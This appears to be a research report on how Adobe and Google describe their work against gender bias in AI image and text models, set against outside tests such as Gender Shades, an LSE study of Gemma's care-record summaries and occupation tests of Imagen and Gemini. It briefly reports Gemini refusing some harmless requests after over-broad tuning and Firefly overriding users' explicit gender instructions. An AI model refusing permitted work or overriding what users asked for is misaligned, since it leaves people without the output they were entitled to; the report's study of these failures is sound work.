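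Adobe's Product Equity team scores products on how they are developed. Adobe describes five levels, from "Absent", where a team does not recognise possible harms related to gender and other identities, to "Leading", where equitable practice is standard. The team's short-term goal was to move as many products as possible to the middle level, "Planned", where a product team is taking formal steps to make changes. A product could reach that level without its pictures becoming any less skewed. Adobe's description of the system does not include any product's score. Adobe's design website has a page about the team that gives its mission, to "drive more equitable outcomes", but no staff numbers or results.

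Newer documents do not supply the missing information. Adobe's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which EU law required for Firefly Image Model 5, reports more than a billion training images and names some of their sources, but does not report how many show women or in what roles. As of September 2026, Adobe still had a web page promising to evaluate all new AI features before they go on sale. The July version of that page linked to the company's principles, the training summary and a long list of security documents, but not to a bias report. The outside certifications that Adobe explains to customers mainly concern security and privacy, and none is an audit of gender bias.

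Adobe is much more specific about copyright than about gender bias. Adobe's *Responsible innovation in the age of generative AI* lists nine commitments on Firefly, all about training data, ownership and creators' rights. The German datasheet has "ethics and bias" in its title, but its promise with the clearest legal force is to cover certain customers' defence costs and damages if Firefly's output infringes intellectual property. It contains no comparable offer for a customer whose advertising campaign is full of gender stereotypes. This makes commercial sense, since companies fear copyright suits, but it leaves the bias promise with much less backing.

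### Two checks by journalists

In March 2024, the news site Semafor tested Firefly on the kinds of prompts that had just led Google to suspend Gemini's pictures of people. *Adobe Firefly repeats the same AI blunders as Google Gemini* (Albergotti, 2024) reported that Firefly drew Black soldiers fighting for Nazi Germany and put Black men and women in scenes of the American constitutional convention of 1787, where every delegate was a white man. When asked for a comic-book character who was an old white man, Firefly drew one and added a Black man, a Black woman and a white woman.

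Adobe replied that Firefly "isn't meant for generating photorealistic depictions of real or historical events", and called the images "inadvertently off base". It said it tests outputs extensively and can fix problems by retraining the model or adjusting filters. Its point about history is fair but does not cover the comic-book character. Two of those four pictures showed a woman when the user had asked for a man. Albergotti also found that a customer had complained about the same kind of request in May 2023, and Adobe had not solved the problem ten months later.

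Albergotti tried only a few prompts and did not report how often each error occurred. His test shows that Firefly's adjustments could override an explicit instruction about gender, but it does not show how Firefly handled an ordinary prompt such as "doctor".

Adobe also said in its reply that it tests whether outputs "match the reality of the world we live in". Taken literally, this is the workforce baseline, under which most pictures of chief executives would show men. But in its own articles, Adobe treats narrow depictions of chief executives as a fault to be corrected. The company could reconcile the two positions by stating which prompts should follow real proportions, but it has not published such a rule.

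A month later, Bloomberg reported that about 5% of the images used to train Firefly had come from other companies' AI tools, including Midjourney (republished in The Star as *Adobe’s ‘ethical’ Firefly AI was trained on Midjourney images*, 2024). Contributors had uploaded them to Adobe Stock, the company's picture library, from which Adobe drew most of its training data. Adobe had promoted Firefly as a more ethical choice than rivals such as Midjourney, trained on pictures taken from across the internet.

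Adobe had not made this clear in its presentations and public posts, although staff had discussed it in two of the company's online groups. In June 2023 one employee wrote there that the finished version would not be trained on AI-generated content. After the release in September, another wrote that Adobe had decided to use it because it "enhances our dataset training model". Several employees told Bloomberg that colleagues had disagreed about the practice since Firefly's early days.

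Adobe responded that the share was small and that every image submitted to Adobe Stock goes through "a rigorous moderation process". It listed checks for intellectual property, trademarks, recognisable characters, logos and artists' names. It did not mention checking the AI-generated images for gender stereotypes carried over from other generators.

The direct effect on gender balance was probably small. Suppose women made up 40% of the doctors in Adobe's other training images and 10% of those in the AI-generated ones. If the AI-generated images were 5% of the total, the overall share of women would fall only to 38.5%. The effect could be greater for subjects for which contributors upload many AI-generated images.

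Bloomberg's findings matter more as evidence about how Adobe publicly describes itself. Adobe's general counsel argued in 2023 that training on "curated, diverse datasets" helps a model produce ethical results, but customers could not judge that argument without knowing what the datasets contained. Rebecca Tushnet, a Harvard law professor, told Bloomberg that Adobe isn't required to disclose its training data as long as it doesn't mislead consumers, but that using rivals' images undermines its claim to be different.

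The EU summary published in 2025 discloses more about AI-generated data, listing synthetic images made by Firefly Image Model 5 itself and by an internal Adobe model. It does not show whether Adobe still uses images made with rivals' models. The official form covers only synthetic data that a company created or had others create for training, so the summary could omit pictures that contributors made with Midjourney and sold through Adobe Stock.

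## What Google says it does about gender bias

Google has promised since 2018 to avoid unfair bias in its AI systems. It described its work on bias in most detail between 2020 and 2022, when it reported on individual products that its staff had tested for gender bias, changed or held back. Google's 2025 and 2026 progress reports are mainly about safety, privacy and security, and the 2026 report does not mention bias.

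### The promise before and after February 2025

The second of the seven AI Principles Google announced in June 2018 was "Avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias." The company said it would try not to affect people unjustly, above all on the basis of "sensitive characteristics", and its examples of these included gender, race, income and sexual orientation. It added that telling fair biases from unfair ones is not always simple and that the answer differs between cultures.

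On 4 February 2025, Google replaced its seven AI principles with three. Google's *Our AI Principles* now mentions bias in only one sentence, which promises careful design, testing, monitoring and safeguards to limit harm and "avoid unfair bias". The sentence does not name gender or any other characteristic. ConductAtlas, a website that monitors company policies, reports in *Google AI Principles* that the wording had not changed by 24 September 2026.

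This is a retreat in one respect, because a critic who shows that a Google product treats women worse than men can no longer point to a principle that names gender. But Google did not define unfair bias or set a limit in either version, so neither promise is easier to disprove than Adobe's. The 2025 text is also more specific about procedure. Google now commits to testing and monitoring, which it either does or doesn't do, whereas in 2018 it promised only to "seek to avoid" unjust impacts.

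Google has also changed how it describes the status of the principles. In 2018 it called them "concrete standards that will actively govern" its work. In *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report*, Google executives Richardson and King (2026) call them "north star standards". This may only be a change of style, but it is harder to show that a company has breached a guiding aim than a concrete standard.

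Three US senators, Edward Markey, Jeffrey Merkley and Peter Welch, wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, on 19 February 2025. They were mainly concerned that Google had dropped its pledges not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. But in the sixth of their seven questions, they quoted Google's new promise on unfair bias and requested "a detailed description of the testing and monitoring Google intends to implement" (Office of Senator Markey, 2025). They set a deadline of 7 March. Google does not appear to have published a reply, though it may have answered privately. A full answer would have given outsiders a list of claims about Google's testing and monitoring to check.

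### Face Match, credit scores and Imagen

In its earlier progress reports, Google discussed gender bias as a problem in particular products. Google's *AI Principles 2020 Progress update* (2020) describes Face Match, which lets a home smart display recognise the person in front of it. Google noted that some facial recognition systems work less well for women and people of colour, and said it had tested the Face Match model for gender and skin-tone bias over several rounds. It gave no error rates, so readers can't tell whether the tests found a gap or whether Google closed it.

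Google also described a tool called Fairness Indicators, which compares a model's error rates across groups. It could show, for instance, that a filter wrongly blocks more posts by women than by men. By 2020, two dozen of Google's internal systems for building AI, including some at YouTube, were using the tool. Google also made it available to outside developers but left its own teams' findings out of the report.

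Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021) describes the clearest case of Google giving up business to keep its promise. In 2019 a review committee at Google Cloud, which sells computing services to companies, considered products for judging people's creditworthiness. It concluded that such a product, built with the technology and data of the time, could have a "disparate impact" related to gender and race, meaning worse results for some groups, even if unintended. The committee confirmed its decision in mid-2020. Another committee turned down many proposals to build such systems for individual customers, and Google Cloud then paused all custom work of this kind until it could reduce the risks.

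This is good evidence that Google's reviewers could stop a project because of gender bias. It is weaker evidence of whether Google can make a product fair, since the company kept its promise here by not building one. Google also gave this account itself, without naming any customers or proposals that an outsider could follow up on.

According to Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update*, the company at first blocked its image generator Imagen from drawing people, even in internal tests. Employees were disappointed, so researchers looked for a safe way to relax the rule. They generated 20,000 synthetic faces and found that existing software could detect the photorealistic ones. Google then let testers make pictures of people as long as no face looked like a photograph.

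That reduced the risk of deepfakes but did nothing about stereotypes. A preliminary internal assessment found that Imagen's pictures of different professions tended "to align with Western gender stereotypes", and Google gave this as one of its reasons for not releasing the model. This is the frankest admission about gender in these reports, but Google gave no figure and left in-depth analysis of the model's biases "to future work". Google later released newer versions of Imagen, including the one that drew the hospital leaders discussed earlier, but without a figure for the original, nobody outside Google can calculate how much they improved.

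### The 2025 and 2026 reports

Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) is organised around safety, privacy and security, the three areas in which the company says it measures its AI. Google states its general policy on bias in one sentence, saying that it prioritises neutral and inclusive design "with a goal of minimizing unfair bias". The report does not use the word "gender", but it names two tests that cover gender, both of which Google ran on its openly downloadable Gemma models.

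WinoBias tests whether a model links pronouns to jobs by stereotype. In the sentence "The lawyer thanked the secretary for the letter he had typed", "he" must be the secretary, but a biased model may pick the lawyer. The tester compares accuracy on sentences that fit the stereotype with accuracy on sentences that go against it. In the other test, BBQ, the model answers questions about two people when the text gives no basis for choosing between them, and the tester records whether it picks the one who fits a stereotype.

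Google reports that Gemma's results were "within acceptable thresholds for meeting internal policies" on such harms, but gives neither the results nor the thresholds. Suppose a model found the right person in 90% of the stereotypical sentences and 70% of the others. A reader of the report could not tell whether Google would consider that 20-point gap acceptable. However, both tests are public and anyone can download Gemma, so outsiders can produce the missing results.

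Google's *Progress Report* (2026) does not mention bias, fairness or gender. It comes closest when it refers to Google's "commitment to equity" in a passage about screening Aboriginal communities in rural Australia for eye disease. The improvements Google lists for its Gemini 3 model are less flattery of users, better resistance to hidden malicious instructions and stronger protection against misuse for cyberattacks.

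The report contains no evidence that Google kept its promise on bias in 2025, though Google may still be testing for gender bias. The report is short and selective, and it covers a year in which AI systems began to act on users' behalf, so it is reasonable for Google to give more space to the resulting dangers.

Google names several outside evaluators in its reports, but it does not credit any of those below with a test for gender bias.

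| Where Google names them | Outside evaluator | What they examined |
|---|---|---|
| Google's 2020 report | BSR, a non-profit organisation that advises companies on human rights | A tool for recognising celebrities, chiefly the risk that customers would use it for surveillance |
| Google's 2025 report | MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks | How safely a Gemma model responds to malicious or vulnerable users |
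| Google's 2026 report | Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode | Severe risks, "from cyber to harmful manipulation" |
| Google's 2026 report | The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, which received early access to models | The same range of severe risks |

For the celebrity tool, Google did "extensive fairness testing" itself and hired BSR for the human rights assessment. (The 2025 report also lists certificates under ISO/IEC 42001 and a "mature" rating from a paid assessor, which concern Google's management procedures.)

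### From launch review to monitoring

Google's review process has changed since the company published its principles in 2018. In 2020, any employee could ask a central team to review a project against the principles. The team consulted specialists, compared the project with past cases and recommended changes. A council of senior executives settled the hardest cases and could stop a project. In 2022, the central team carried out hundreds of reviews, supported by a group called ProFair (short for "product fairness") that tested products for bias. Google reported that most ProFair consultations ended in approval, provided the product team followed the reviewers' suggestions.

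Google now says it reviews models separately from the products built on them. A forum at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, approves the release of models. Products go through central risk reviews by experts, and some go to further review forums. Before a launch, executives with expertise in responsible AI consider the test results, the remaining risks and the safeguards. Google often releases a product in stages, starting with employees and trusted outside testers, then expanding to more users and countries.

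Part of the evidence for these decisions comes from red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Google's team for harmful content completed more than 350 exercises in 2025. Google's previous report listed a total of just over 150. The company names child safety and content safety among the areas the team covers, but does not say how many exercises, if any, dealt with gender.

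Red teaming is poorly suited to finding skewed depictions of men and women. It works well when a single answer is enough to show a fault, such as instructions for making a weapon. One picture of a male doctor is not a fault, and a skew appears only when someone makes an ordinary request many times and counts the results. An image generator could therefore pass all 350 adversarial exercises and still draw every nurse as a woman.

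Monitoring after launch has a similar weakness. Google invites users to rate answers with a thumb up or down, studies records of how people use its products and follows complaints on social media. But a user who asks for one picture of a surgeon and gets a man has no reason to complain. Google has the data to find a gender pattern by counting the men and women in a large sample of pictures from its products, but it does not mention such a count when it describes its monitoring.

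### What model cards were meant to show

A model card is a short public document that describes an AI model. Google compares it to a nutrition label. Google researchers proposed the format in 2019, and the company reprinted their suggested headings in its 2025 report. One heading is for factors that might affect performance, including demographic groups. Another is for "unitary" results, which cover one factor at a time, and "intersectional" results, which cover combinations of factors.

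A hypothetical face detector, tested on equal numbers of men and women, misses 5% of all faces. The unitary results might show that it misses 3% of men and 7% of women. If half the women had lighter skin and half had darker skin, the intersectional results might show that it misses 2% of lighter-skinned women and 12% of darker-skinned women. A buyer who saw only the overall 5% would not know about these differences.

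In 2022, Google wrote that a model card reports how a model performs "when tested for fairness". In 2025, it said it had adapted the cards to generative AI. Newer cards, such as the one for Imagen 3, keep some of the 2019 categories and prioritize clarity and practical use. They cover limitations, risks and safeguards, and ethical and safety considerations. Google did not specify whether results by demographic group were among the categories kept.

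A technical reason for changing the format is that a chatbot or an image generator has no single error rate, whereas a face detector is either right or wrong about each face, so its errors are easy to sort by gender. But Google could still report results for an image generator under the old heading, such as the share of women in 100 pictures of each of 20 jobs, with the baseline it considers appropriate for each job.

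### Changes to Google Translate and Cloud Vision

Google's best published measurement of progress on gender bias concerns translation. Some languages leave a person's gender unspecified where English requires a choice. The Turkish pronoun "o" can mean "he" or "she", so a translation program has to choose one, and it may choose "he" for a doctor and "she" for a nurse. *Responsible AI*, a Google company post, says the Google Translate website shows both a feminine and a masculine translation for some gender-neutral words. The user can then choose the gender, which the software would otherwise have chosen by stereotype.

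That does not help with longer texts, where an earlier sentence may show the person's gender. Spanish speakers often leave out the subject pronoun, so a biography might name a woman once and then continue with sentences that mean "was born in Lima" and "won a prize". Software that translates one sentence at a time can't use her name to choose between "he" and "she" in those later sentences, so it has to guess. Google's researchers built a model that takes the surrounding sentences into account.

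To test its new translation model, Google assembled Wikipedia biographies of people from 90 countries, with equal numbers of men and women, and translations between English and Spanish or German. Because each person's gender was known, Google could count every wrong pronoun as an error. The new model made 67% fewer gender errors than earlier models that translated sentence by sentence.

This claim is about results, and Google published the test set, so outsiders can run the same test on any translation product. But the 2022 report does not give the starting error rate. A fall from 30% to 10% and a fall from 3% to 1% are both reductions of about 67%, but the first would matter far more to users. Google also acknowledged that the test set covers only one part of the problem and that Wikipedia had fewer biographies of non-binary people.

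In February 2020 Google told software developers that Cloud Vision, a service that labels the contents of pictures, would no longer tag people as "man" or "woman" and would use "person" instead. Google said that nobody can infer a person's gender from appearance, and cited its principle on unfair bias. The change prevents Cloud Vision from labelling a woman as a man, but researchers also can't use its labels to count the women in a large set of pictures, as Gupta and Brown did with DeepFace.

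### Gemini's pictures of people in February 2024

The best-known failure of Google's work on bias came from an attempt to correct bias. In February 2024, users of the Gemini assistant found that it inaccurately put women and people of colour into historical scenes. It generated ethnically diverse German soldiers of the Second World War and female US senators in the 1800s, although no woman served in the Senate until 1922. Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people on 22 February.

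Prabhakar Raghavan, then the senior vice-president responsible for the product, explained the next day that Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people. Google wanted to avoid faults seen in earlier image generators and to give users around the world more than one type of person when they asked for, say, a football player. But the tuning failed to account for prompts that clearly should not produce a range. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. Google began to restore Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people in late August 2024, using Imagen 3.

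By Google's own account, it was trying to keep its promise and applied the correction too widely. The company has to choose a baseline for a prompt like "a doctor", which leaves gender open, but the historical record settles the gender of a senator in 1850. Gemini would have scored high on both prompts in a test that rewarded only variety, so a useful test also needs prompts for which a varied answer is wrong. Firefly made similar mistakes when Semafor tested it a few weeks later.

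Like Adobe, Google must have had some target, but Raghavan did not say in his explanation what share of women Google intended for any prompt. Google does not discuss the episode in its 2025 progress report.

### Timnit Gebru and the independence of internal critics

Much of what Google has published about bias depends on employees being free to criticise its technology. In December 2020 the company parted with one of its best-known internal critics, Timnit Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics team. She had co-written the Gender Shades study before joining Google and the model-card proposal while working there. Google's 2020 progress report lists another paper she co-wrote, on how companies should audit their own algorithms.

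The dispute was over a paper on the dangers of large language models, including their tendency to absorb bias from their training text. Google told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove Google employees' names from it. Gebru says she asked Google to explain how it had reached that decision, set conditions for staying, and offered to discuss a leaving date if Google could not meet them. She says Google then fired her. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, told staff that the paper ignored relevant research and fell short of the company's standard for publication. He said Google had declined her conditions and accepted her resignation.

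In its 2021 report, Google referred to the case without naming her. It wrote that "after a prominent researcher left", it had revised its research review process to make it more consistent and transparent, and had appointed personnel specialists to review some sensitive departures. By both accounts of her departure, Google could prevent its own researchers from publishing a critical paper under its name.

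In 2026, Google decided to move its 90-person AI responsibility team from DeepMind to its global affairs department, which again raised the question of independence. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reports fears that the team would lose access and independence. Darth Sahara's (2026) Russian news report, *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind*, adds that the move was to take effect in September and that the new department handles relations with governments. The team assesses the risks of Gemini, including chemical, biological and nuclear threats. If its work also covers gender bias, the staff who check Google's promise will now report to the department that represents the company.

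## What outside researchers found when they tested the products

Researchers can test a company's product without its permission. Tests of Google's models in 2025 found that one played down women's care needs compared with men's, and that others exaggerated the gender imbalance in some jobs. There is much less evidence on Adobe's Firefly. The study that made this kind of test influential didn't cover either company.

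### Gender Shades and its follow-up

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested software that labels a face as male or female, sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. (Google offered no such product to the public when they ran the test, in April and May 2017.)

Existing collections of test faces were poorly suited to comparing groups. In one, darker-skinned women made up 4.4% of the people, so software that got every one of them wrong could still have scored more than 95%. Buolamwini and Gebru built a new collection from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose countries with many women in parliament, and darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the new collection. A dermatologist assigned the final skin type labels.

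| Company | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | Widest gap, 2017 | Widest gap, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 21 points | 2 points |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 34 points | 4 points |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 34 points | 17 points |
| Amazon | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Unknown | 31 points |
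| Kairos | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Unknown | 23 points |

(The first four columns of figures are error rates from 2017. The gaps are between each product's best and worst group.)

All three products had error rates 8 to 21 percentage points higher for women than for men. Microsoft's software was almost 94% accurate overall, but it misclassified one in five darker-skinned women and no lighter-skinned men.

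Buolamwini and Gebru looked at the South African portraits separately because the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, which might have explained the result. The South African portraits were of good quality and covered a wide range of skin types. On these, Microsoft's product made errors only on darker-skinned women, at a rate of 23.8%. Skin colour may be only indirectly linked to the errors. The researchers suggest that it may go together with face shapes or styles of appearance that were rare in the companies' training data.

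Gebru worked at Microsoft Research by the time the paper came out, but the test used only access that any customer could get, and the paper criticised Microsoft along with its competitors.

The researchers sent their results to IBM, Microsoft and Face++ in December 2017 and published them, with the companies' names, in February 2018. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos. By then the original three companies had all released new versions, and their error rates on darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. Amazon's software misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's misclassified 22.5%, but neither misclassified any lighter-skinned men.

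This suggests, but doesn't prove, that public naming pushed companies to act. Nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so their products may have improved too. The three named companies may also have improved mainly on this kind of test. The researchers had not released their collection of portraits, but the paper contained enough information for a company to rebuild it.

### Gemma's summaries of care records

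The most relevant test of a Google text model comes from the London School of Economics (LSE). Social workers in England keep long written records, and some councils now use language models to summarise them. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) examined whether a model summarises the same record differently when the person it describes is a woman. A strength of this swap test is that it used real records.

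Rickman started with notes on 3,046 older people in the care of one London council and selected the passages in which a social worker described the person's needs. Changing "she" to "he" in some passages, such as those mentioning a mastectomy, would not produce a comparable history, so Rickman removed records that mentioned sex-specific body parts. Rickman also removed records that mentioned domestic violence, as well as very short and very long passages.

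Meta's Llama 3 model then rewrote each remaining passage for the other gender, changing "Mrs Smith" to "Mr Smith" and "her one-bedroom flat" to "his one-bedroom flat". Rickman used another program to check that both versions had the same number of sentences and the same number of words in each, not counting words such as "man" and "woman". That left 617 matched pairs, 361 originally about women and 256 about men, with an average age of 82.5.

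Four models summarised both versions of every record at six length settings, which produced 29,616 summaries. LSE's press release calls these "pairs", but the design gives 14,808 pairs. Two of the models, Google's Gemma and Llama 3, were from 2024. The other two, Google's T5 and Meta's BART, were from 2019 and served as a comparison.

| Number of uses in the summaries | Gemma, women | Gemma, men | Llama 3, women | Llama 3, men |
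|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words about physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 | 13,696 | 13,618 |
| Words about mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 | 2,930 | 2,912 |
| "Unable" | 276 | 373 | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| "Complex" | 105 | 167 | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| "Disabled" | 1 | 18 | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Gemma used about 5% more words on physical health and 8% more on mental health when the person was a man. These average differences are modest, and "disabled" appeared only 18 times in 3,702 summaries about men. But a social worker reads one summary at a time, and some pairs of summaries differed a great deal. In one pair, Gemma described an 84-year-old man living alone with "a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility". When the same person was a woman, Gemma described her as "independent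 and able to maintain her personal care". In another pair, Gemma listed the man's delirium, chest infection and Covid-19 but wrote "health complications" for the woman.

The differences between men's and women's summaries came mainly from Gemma leaving out women's illnesses rather than inventing illnesses for men. Rickman searched all the summaries for 54 medical terms that did not appear in the original records and found only 18 invented uses, 11 of them about women. Gemma also tended to open a woman's summary by describing the document ("The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs") and a man's by describing the man.

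Rickman also ran the summaries through software that scores how positive a text sounds, and Gemma's summaries of women scored as more positive than its summaries of men. In most settings that would look like a bias in women's favour, but social care is given according to need, so a positive summary can leave someone without a service. A test based on these scores alone could therefore have been misleading. Rickman discarded one of the scoring programs because it gave different scores to the original records when only the gender changed.

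The main weakness is that Llama 3 prepared the records and was also one of the models tested. It may summarise text in its own style more evenly, which could make it look less biased than it is. That would not obviously explain why Gemma treated the two genders differently, since Gemma received both versions in the same style. Rickman also repeated the exercise with about 400 artificial case notes and got similar results for both models. However, Rickman notes that other researchers found more gender bias in Llama 3 when it summarised Wikipedia content.

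Nobody has shown that the bias changed anyone's care. Rickman did not test how social workers respond to the summaries, and LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women’s health needs in social care* (2025) says it is unclear which models councils use. LSE claimed only that more than half of England's local authorities use language models of some kind. Technology Magazine's *Gender Biases in Google's AI Compromise Healthcare, LSE Says* overstated this by reporting that the systems in use at those authorities were underplaying women's health concerns.

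Google said its teams would examine the findings. According to Technology Magazine, it also pointed out that Rickman had tested the first generation of Gemma when the third was already out, and that it had never suggested using Gemma for medical purposes.

The point about versions is fair, because the study can't show how a later Gemma behaves, but a higher version number isn't evidence that the problem has gone. Rickman's code and artificial case notes are public, so Google could run the same test on a newer model and publish the result. The point about medical use is weaker. People commonly use language models to summarise documents, and a developer who downloads Gemma for that purpose has no particular reason to expect the summary to change with the gender of the person described.

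The two gender tests that Google reported for Gemma, WinoBias and BBQ, would probably not have detected this problem, because a model could do well on both and still leave a woman's chest infection out of a summary.

Researchers have also looked at what Google's chatbots refuse to write. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) describes work in which Balestri studied Gemini 2.0 Flash and OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o and found that moderation was stricter for sexual and female-specific content than for violent or male-specific content. This gender bias differs from the one in the care summaries and would not show up in a count of pronouns or adjectives.

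### Google's image models across occupations

Three groups of researchers tested Google's image generators in 2025 with prompts that named a job but no gender. Their results differed because they asked for different jobs.

| Test | Google model | People requested | Pictures | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contreras | Imagen 4 | Workers in typically male jobs | 25 | 96% |
| Contreras | Imagen 4 | Workers in jobs typical of neither gender | 25 | 44% |
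| Contreras | Imagen 4 | Workers in typically female jobs | 25 | 16% |
| Raza and colleagues | Imagen 4 | Chief executives | 10 | 50% |
| Raza and colleagues | Imagen 4 | Software engineers | 10 | 100% |
| Raza and colleagues | Imagen 4 | Nurses | 10 | 0% |
| Beldagli and colleagues | Gemini | Heads of three hospital departments | 300 | 57% |
| Beldagli and colleagues | Gemini | Anaesthesia specialists | 100 | 74% |
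| Beldagli and colleagues | Gemini | Intensive care fellows | 100 | 99% |

Contreras sent the same 75 prompts, each naming a different job, to 13 generators in July and August 2025, including three versions of Imagen 4. Each generator drew one picture per prompt, except that two of them refused a total of ten prompts. For jobs with no strong gender association, the generators drew men 68% of the time on average, with OpenAI's GPT Image 1 at 88% and Imagen 4 at 44%, which is close to an even split.

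Imagen 4 exaggerated the gender imbalance in male-dominated jobs. Contreras measured this by comparing how far the pictures and the real workforce were from an equal split. Men hold about 81% of typically male jobs in the US, 31 points above half. Imagen 4 drew men in 96% of its pictures of those jobs, 46 points above half, so it exaggerated the imbalance by 48%. For typically female jobs, the real share of men was 17% and Imagen 4 drew 16%, an exaggeration of only 3%. Contreras reports the average of the two, about 26%, as the model's score.

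Amazon's Nova Canvas drew men in 64% of the typically male jobs and 38% of the typically female ones, much closer to an equal split than any other generator. Contreras, who takes parity as the goal, treats this as the fairest result. But Nova Canvas also understated the real imbalance in the workforce by more than half, so a reader who prefers that baseline would rate it lower.

With 25 pictures per category, these figures have a margin of error of about 20 points either way when the true split is even. Contreras's firm, Aymara, makes the software that generated the prompts and judged the pictures, so the firm has an interest in showing that such software is useful. A human checked 140 of the judgments and agreed with 135.

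*Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (Raza, Powers and colleagues, 2025) used only ten pictures per prompt, so its percentages need even more caution. Imagen 4 drew ten men when asked for software engineers. But in the US figures that Gupta and Brown use, 22% of computer programmers are women, and a generator that matched that share would still draw ten men about one time in twelve. Ten female nurses out of ten is even less surprising, because so few US nurses are men.

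The researchers also repeated each request with added instructions to show diversity, as a user might to correct the skew. The share of women in Imagen's pictures rose from none to 90% for software engineers, from 50% to 90% for chief executives and from 40% to 100% for athletes. For nurses it fell from 100% to 40%, and for teachers it stayed at 100%. Shifts that large are unlikely to be due to chance, even with ten pictures. A customer who asked for variety would often have replaced one lopsided set with another, so companies can't safely leave the problem to users.

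In *Visual representation bias in artificial intelligence–generated depictions*, Beldagli, Aydin and colleagues (2026) tested a narrower range of jobs with larger samples. In July and August 2025 they asked Gemini and three other image generators for portraits of staff in anaesthesia, pain medicine and intensive care, using prompts such as "A photo of an anesthesiologist". Each generator produced 100 single-person portraits for each of ten roles, and two anaesthetists recorded the apparent sex of each person. About 30% of Gemini's portraits showed women, compared with 11% for OpenAI's DALL-E 3, the lowest share, and 44% for Midjourney, the highest.

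The researchers conclude that the generators favoured men most in senior positions, but their figures for Gemini show a different pattern. Its three department head roles were the most balanced, with 39% to 47% women (one other role tied at 39%). Its results for hospital leaders were roughly in line with those for Imagen 3 discussed earlier. The extreme results were for fellows, who are doctors in advanced training. Only 1 of 100 intensive care fellows and 5 of 100 pain fellows were women.

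The wording may partly explain this result, because "fellow" is also an old-fashioned word for a man. DALL-E drew almost no female fellows either. But Midjourney showed women in 82% of its pictures of pain fellows, so the word did not have the same effect on every model. Repeating the test with "doctor in advanced training" would help show whether the word affected the results.

The share of women in Gemini's images also varied with the number of people the researchers requested. Women made up about 36% of the people in groups of ten, compared with 30% in single portraits.

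### Whether newer versions are less skewed

Companies often answer a critical study by saying that the tested version is out of date, as Google did with Gemma. That reply is convincing only if newer versions tend to be less biased. The best evidence on image generators comes from another company's models. Gupta and Brown gave the same prompts to four generations of Stable Diffusion and collected 2,000 pictures from each.

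The share of men in the pictures was 77% in the first two generations, rose to 81% in the third and fell to 70% in the fourth. Most of that drop came from jobs that women have traditionally held, where the share of men fell from 66% to 45%. The imbalance grew in other jobs, such as pilots, who were 80% to 88% men in the earlier generations and 98% in the newest.

The fourth and newest generation drew fewer men overall, but its pictures of individual jobs were about as lopsided as the first generation's, because shifts in opposite directions nearly cancelled out. On average, the pictures of a given job were 29 points away from an equal split of men and women in both generations.

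Gupta and Brown also point out that the third generation, the most skewed of the four, was among the most widely used. A company can release a fairer model while many customers still use an older one, so saying that a test is out of date is only a partial defence.

Using the care records, Rickman found 34 words that Google's Gemma model used significantly more often for one gender, but only two such words for T5, a Google text model released five years earlier. The comparison is rough because T5 wrote much less about each person, so there was less text in which men and women could be described differently. Still, it gives no sign that the newer model improved. The tests of Google's image generators, Imagen 3 and Imagen 4, covered different jobs with different prompts, so comparing their results would not show whether Imagen improved.

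### The thin evidence on Firefly

AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit organisation that investigates automated systems, tested Adobe's Firefly, which none of the three 2025 comparisons of image generators included. It chose Firefly partly because Adobe had promised to make countering harmful bias a priority. For *Some image generators produce more problematic stereotypes than others*, it gave the same four prompts to Firefly, Midjourney and the Russian generator Kandinsky, and considered 16 pictures from each.

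Two of the prompts, a doctor talking to a nurse and a presidential candidate giving a speech, were useful for testing gender bias. The other two were mainly about nationality and race. Midjourney did worst, showing only white men as presidential candidates. Firefly appeared to rewrite prompts automatically so that its pictures included various genders and skin tones, though AlgorithmWatch found the effect "a bit blunt" and sometimes comical. Firefly also adapted the pictures to the user's country, adding Spanish or German flags behind the candidates.

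This offers modest outside support for Alexandru Costin's account of how Adobe varies the people in Firefly's pictures. But AlgorithmWatch inferred the rewriting from the results, without seeing the rewritten prompts. It also published no count of men and women, and 16 pictures would have been too few for a reliable one.

Semafor's later test likewise showed individual failures without measuring how common they were. The most informative figure is still from Gandhi and colleagues, who found that 54% of the ophthalmologists in Firefly's images were men, but that figure covers only one medical specialty. A generator can be balanced for eye doctors and very lopsided for surgeons or secretaries, as Gemini was balanced for department heads but not for fellows.

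These tests do not answer the most basic questions about Adobe's promise: what share of the people Firefly draws across a broad range of jobs are women, whether that share has changed since the company began its work on stereotypes, and whether it differs between countries. Firefly's absence from the larger comparisons is not evidence for or against its fairness.

### How far an outside test can reach

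An outside test can disprove a company's claim about what its product produces, but Google has not promised any particular share of women in Gemini's pictures. Finding one woman among 100 pictured intensive care fellows is therefore evidence of a skew, but it doesn't show that Google broke a commitment.

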